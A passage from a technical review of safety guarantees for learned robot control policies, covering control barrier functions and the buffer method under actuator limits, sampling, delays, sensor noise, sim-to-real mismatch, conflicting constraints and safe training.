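The designer can close this gap by requiring more braking and covering fewer starting states. If the constant term in the vertex condition rises from 1.06 to 2.12 rad/s², the pole is certain to stop within 0.23 seconds. If the cart starts between −0.66 and 0.74 metres and moves right at no more than 0.24 m/s, it then stays within its limits until the pole stops. These figures come from the pendulum's equation; with a black box, the designer would need a bound on the cart's acceleration instead.

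### What the actuators can deliver

Suppose a push d that depends on the state acts on the rescaled cart, so that ÿ = u + d with |d| ≤ 0.2 and |u| ≤ 1. The designer uses ε = 0.2, and the condition at the vertex where the cart enters at full speed is

u + d ≤ −0.4 − βẏ_max

If the push there takes its worst value, d = 0.2, a cart entering at speed 1 needs u = −1.6, which the brakes cannot deliver. Reducing ẏ_max to 0.6 also reduces β to 0.6, and the required input becomes u = −0.96. The highest entry speed that works is about 0.63, although full braking against the same push would stop a cart from a speed of 1.26 before the wall.

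Part of this loss comes from treating the plant as a black box. A designer who knew that the plant was ÿ = u + d could require u ≤ −0.2 − βẏ. This *robust margin* works against any push of up to 0.2, even one that changes unpredictably over time, and the highest entry speed would be 0.89. The black-box condition in effect counts the same push three times, once in the measured acceleration and twice in the 2ε.

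Actuators clip commands that exceed their limits, which can add a kink to the policy inside the buffer. For ẏ_max = 1, the policy u = −0.6 − ẏ meets the condition before clipping, but above a speed of 0.4 the brakes deliver only −1. A cart that enters the buffer at nearly full speed under a constant forward push of 0.2 initially decelerates at 0.8, less than the braking inequality requires. It still stops at about y = 0.65, but the theorem no longer guarantees this.

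The proof can still work when brake commands are clipped, as long as the designer checks the vertices with the clipped commands. A command clipped from below is a convex function of the state, so inside the buffer it never exceeds the weighted average of its values at the vertices. If y^(r) rises with the command in the affine approximation, the vertex argument still holds. Weak brakes can then make a policy fail the check, but they can't make an unsafe policy pass. A command clipped from above is concave, so an unsafe policy could pass the same check.

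### Between two updates

The theorem assumes that the policy reacts continuously, but a digital controller measures the state at intervals and holds its command in between. Suppose the rescaled cart is at y = −0.01 with a speed of 0.98 when the controller applies u = 1 and holds it for 0.02 time units. The cart crosses y = 0 about halfway through the interval at a speed of about 0.990. A continuous policy would start braking there, while the speed is still below the bound of 1. The sampled controller next acts at y = 0.0098, where the speed is 1.00 and already exceeds the bound of 0.9902. If it applies u = −ẏ from then on, the cart's position tends to y = 1.0098, slightly past the wall.

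Unlike the relative-degree-one theorem, the high-relative-degree theorem has no version for discrete time steps. For the rescaled cart, a lower entry speed is enough to make up for this. With a measurement interval of 0.02, if the speed at the last measurement before the buffer is below 0.96, the cart is below the bound at the next measurement, whatever the command was. With an interval of 0.2, the limit falls to 0.65. Inside the buffer, holding the command between measurements does no harm in this example, because the controller brakes for the speed at the start of each interval, when the cart is moving faster.

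On other plants the braking can weaken between updates, and the condition then needs an extra margin. Liu, Xiao and Belta (2025), in *Sampling-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical and Finite-Time Constrained Control*, derive one for HOCBF filters. With linear functions in the chain and a last gain of k, the filter requires at each update

ψ̇_(r−1) ≥ −ψ_(r−1)(1 − e^(−kΔt))/Δt + ½MΔt

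where Δt is the interval and M bounds the second derivative of ψ_(r−1) while the filter holds its command. Under this condition, ψ_(r−1) stays above a parabola that opens downward and is nonnegative at both ends of the interval. The parabola is therefore nonnegative in between as well. For the rescaled cart with both gains equal to 1, M is 1. At y = 0.2 and speed 0.3, an interval of 0.02 lowers the highest permitted acceleration only from 0.2 to 0.185.

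The drawback of tightening the filter was much greater in simulation. A robot that updated its command every 0.1 seconds had to pass a round obstacle and reach a target behind it within 5 seconds. With the ordinary HOCBF filter, the robot crossed the obstacle's edge when it started facing the obstacle directly or at 15 degrees to it. The tightened filter prevented this, but from all four starting directions the robot eventually reached a state where no command satisfied every constraint.

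Liu and colleagues solved this with a *slack variable* ω between 0 and 1. The original condition requires ψ_(r−1) at the next update to be at least e^(−kΔt) times its current value. The relaxed condition multiplies this lower bound by ω, which lets ψ_(r−1) fall toward zero faster but never below it. The robot then reached the target safely from all four directions. The program could still have no solution in other situations, since even ω = 0 may require more than the actuators can deliver.

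The buffer method could use the same idea by adding ½MΔt to the braking required at each vertex, where M now bounds the rate of change of y^(r) + βy^(r−1). For the pendulum, an angular acceleration of −11 rad/s² with β = 10 means M must be at least about 110, so the extra braking at 50 updates a second would be at least 1.1 rad/s². Most of this extra braking is unnecessary, because the change due to this acceleration makes the braking inequality easier to satisfy. A one-sided bound would leave that change out. Either bound requires knowing how fast the plant's response can change, which is as hard to get from samples as a Lipschitz constant.

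Other sampled-data methods need similar bounds. *Safe Payload Transfer with Ship-Mounted Cranes* (2025) uses robust barrier functions to cover the time between samples, with moving obstacles and uncertain dynamics. *Adversarial Robustness for Matrix Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (2026) bounds the worst change in the barrier condition over a sampling interval, for high-relative-degree constraints and for groups of robots that may include adversaries.

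A delay acts much like a long interval. If the cart's commands take 0.1 time units to act, the old command persists after the cart enters the buffer, so the entry speed has to be below about 0.81. A controller that knows the delay can avoid most of this reduction in entry speed by predicting the state when its command will take effect. A black-box simulator can predict that state by replaying the commands already sent, but any error in the simulator then becomes an error in the measured state. *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025) addresses the harder case in which the model omits the delay, though only for linear plants.

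### Noisy sensors and estimated derivatives

A small but persistent sensor error can make the buffer fail. Suppose the rescaled cart follows u = −ẏ, but its speed sensor reads 0.01 too low. A cart that enters the buffer at speed 0.9 then slows to 0.01 instead of stopping, and hits the wall after 11 time units. With the same error, an HOCBF filter with both gains equal to 1 could let the cart settle at y = 1.02, which also violates the constraint, but the violation stops growing. The difference again comes from the zero gains in the buffer's barrier chain.

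A small robust margin fixes this. Because the policy is affine in the buffer, the designer can use its slope to calculate how much a sensor error changes the command. For this cart, braking harder by 0.01 is enough. The designer also has to lower y_max by the largest error in the position measurement and make the policy affine on a slightly larger region than the buffer. Otherwise, a state just inside the buffer could appear to be outside it, where the policy is unconstrained.

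The margin grows when the controller has to estimate derivatives. If a sensor measures only position, to within 0.001, the controller can estimate speed by dividing the difference between two readings by the time between them. A short gap amplifies the noise, while a long one gives an outdated speed. For the rescaled cart, whose acceleration is at most 1, the best gap is 0.063 time units, and the speed estimate can still be wrong by up to 0.063.

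At relative degree three, the controller also needs the acceleration. Even if the third derivative never exceeds 1, the best estimate from three equally spaced readings can be off by 0.3, almost a third of the cart's full braking power. A state estimator that combines many readings would do better, but it requires a model of the plant or the noise. The guarantee for higher r therefore depends on good sensors as well as a good policy.

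### From the simulator to the machine

*POLICEd RL* assumes no mismatch between the simulated plant and the real one, and Bouvier and colleagues write that robust control theory can readily extend it to uncertain dynamics. The extension is simple on paper. If the machine's y^(r) exceeds the simulator's by at most m anywhere in the buffer, the designer subtracts m from the right-hand side of the vertex condition:

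y^(r) ≤ −2ε − βv_r − m

Throughout the buffer, the simulated plant then brakes harder than the braking inequality requires by at least m, so the real machine still satisfies the inequality. If the real brakes deliver 80 per cent of the commanded braking, the cart's highest entry speed falls from 1 to 0.89.

Finding m is the difficult part, because the bound must hold for the real machine at every state in the buffer, including those close to the limit at high speed. No choice of m preserves the guarantee if the relative degree is wrong, for example because the simulator omits an actuator lag.

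CAP shows that a measured margin can have drawbacks even for an easier constraint. CAP is a layer that limits the contact force during assembly. This constraint is easier because the robot's command affects the force directly, not only through its derivatives. A learned policy chooses a target position 15 times a second, and a low-level controller pulls the robot toward it, recalculating the force 120 times a second. From the controller's equations, CAP computes an interval of commands for each axis that keeps the modelled force within a budget, and clips the policy's command to that interval. It reserves part of the budget for changes in force as the robot moves between target updates.

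The theorem bounds the modelled force. To turn this into a limit on the measured force, Bagci and colleagues compared the two in separate calibration runs and set aside a margin. For peg insertion, the margin was 0.784 newtons, about 16 per cent of the 5-newton limit. Because it is estimated from sampled runs, it can be too small, as can a sampled ε. The layer also takes the controller's gains and other settings directly from the simulator, but some of these would be uncertain on a real robot.

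The force bound can also fail when no command satisfies all the limits on force, speed and target position. CAP then applies the limits one after another in a fixed order, and the bound holds only under further conditions. In simulation, the robot completed 97.6 per cent of peg insertions, 92.4 per cent of gear meshings and 89.9 per cent of nut threadings without exceeding 5 newtons.

A common alternative to a margin is *domain randomization*, which varies the simulator during training so that the policy learns to handle many versions of the machine. Mestres and colleagues trained policies for a Unitree G1 humanoid and a small Crazyflie drone this way. For the humanoid, they varied contact friction, disturbances to the body, and errors in the joint sensors and centre of mass. For the drone, they varied thrust, drag, and command and feedback delays.

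Both policies ran on the real robots without further training. The humanoid walked, squatted and crawled, and the drone avoided moving obstacles, including two that approached it. The drone's policy commands velocity, so an obstacle constraint has relative degree one in the model, but the real drone has to tilt and accelerate before it reaches the commanded velocity. Randomizing the delays apparently prepared the policy for this lag. The tests are good evidence that the policies transfer, but they don't bound the probability of a violation.

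A designer could get such a bound by checking the finished policy on randomly drawn simulator variants that it had not trained on. By the earlier random-sample calculation, if the policy passed on all of 4,603 variants, the designer could be 99 per cent confident that it would fail on at most 0.1 per cent of such variants. For the pendulum, the vertex checks would take about 55,000 queries, although each variant would also need a valid ε. The result would apply to the real pendulum only if the random variants included one close enough to it.

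### Several limits at once

Bouvier and colleagues propose using several affine regions to handle more than one limit, which mPOLICE can provide. Plain POLICE may be enough for the two sides of a falling pole, although it also makes the policy affine between the two buffers. The loss in performance may be small, because linear feedback is a standard way to balance a pole near the vertical.

Separate regions are not enough when the limits conflict. The cart's position also has relative degree two, and the designer might give it its own buffer to keep the cart away from the end of the track. When the pole enters its buffer at 1 rad/s, the published condition requires the cart to accelerate to the right at about 5.4 m/s². If the cart is also moving right inside the position buffer, the position condition forbids any acceleration to the right. No command satisfies both conditions, so the designer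 has to exclude such states from the guarantee and prove that the policy never reaches them.

Filters have the same difficulty. *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* notes that limits with different relative degrees each need their own chain of conditions, and that finding a set that remains invariant under all of them is not trivial. The slack variables of Liu and colleagues help when the conditions are merely too tight. In a second simulation, their robot avoided three obstacles while reaching three target regions by set deadlines, and the program had a solution throughout the 22 seconds. Slack can't help the pendulum's cart, because its two limits require opposite commands.

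### Violations during training

The buffer theorem covers only a policy that has passed the vertex check, so earlier policies in training have no guarantee. Training also deliberately creates dangerous situations by placing the plant at the vertices to see what the policy does. This is harmless in a simulator. In their relative-degree-one experiments, Bouvier and colleagues ended the pendulum's run after a violation. In the robot-arm simulation, they cancelled any move into the forbidden region and left the arm where it was, which is not possible on hardware.

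One solution is to run a safety layer from the start of training, as in Zhao and colleagues' safe-set algorithm and the funnel guard. Bagci and colleagues kept CAP active from the first random actions. Compared with adding CAP only after training, this raised the rate of success within the force limit by 37.8 percentage points for gear meshing and 42.3 for nut threading.

Mestres and colleagues instead restrict how the policy changes from one update to the next. Their method, RSGF-RL, uses a number V that is zero or negative when the policy meets its safety requirement, for example that at most 1 per cent of runs contain a collision. Each update moves the network's weights by a multiple of a vector ξ. The method chooses the ξ closest to the direction of fastest improvement in reward that satisfies

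aV + ∇V·ξ + (b/2)‖ξ‖² ≤ 0

with positive constants a and b. This is a barrier condition in which the network's weights take the place of the plant's state and −V takes the place of h. The last term allows for the finite size of each update, much as ½MΔt allows for the time between commands.

If V and its gradient were known exactly and the updates were small enough, a policy that starts safe would remain safe throughout training. In practice, the method estimates both from trial runs. Mestres and colleagues prove that, with high probability, V then stays below a small positive number that depends on the bias of the estimates and the number of runs. Tightening the requirement by that number keeps V within the original limit with high probability. If the first policy is unsafe, V decreases toward the same small number.

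The theorem requires far more runs than anyone could use. For a network with 100,000 weights and gradient estimates whose components never exceed 1, achieving a sampling error of 0.01 with 99 per cent confidence over 1,000 updates takes about 49 billion runs per update. Mestres and colleagues also have no tight bound on the bias of their estimates, and they describe the guarantee as loose compared with the safety they observed. In simulation, the drone's violation rate stayed low throughout training, while ordinary PPO with safety penalties achieved a higher return but was less safe.

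Even if all the assumptions held, the theorem would limit only how often violations occur, and a few crashes during training can be expensive on a real robot.
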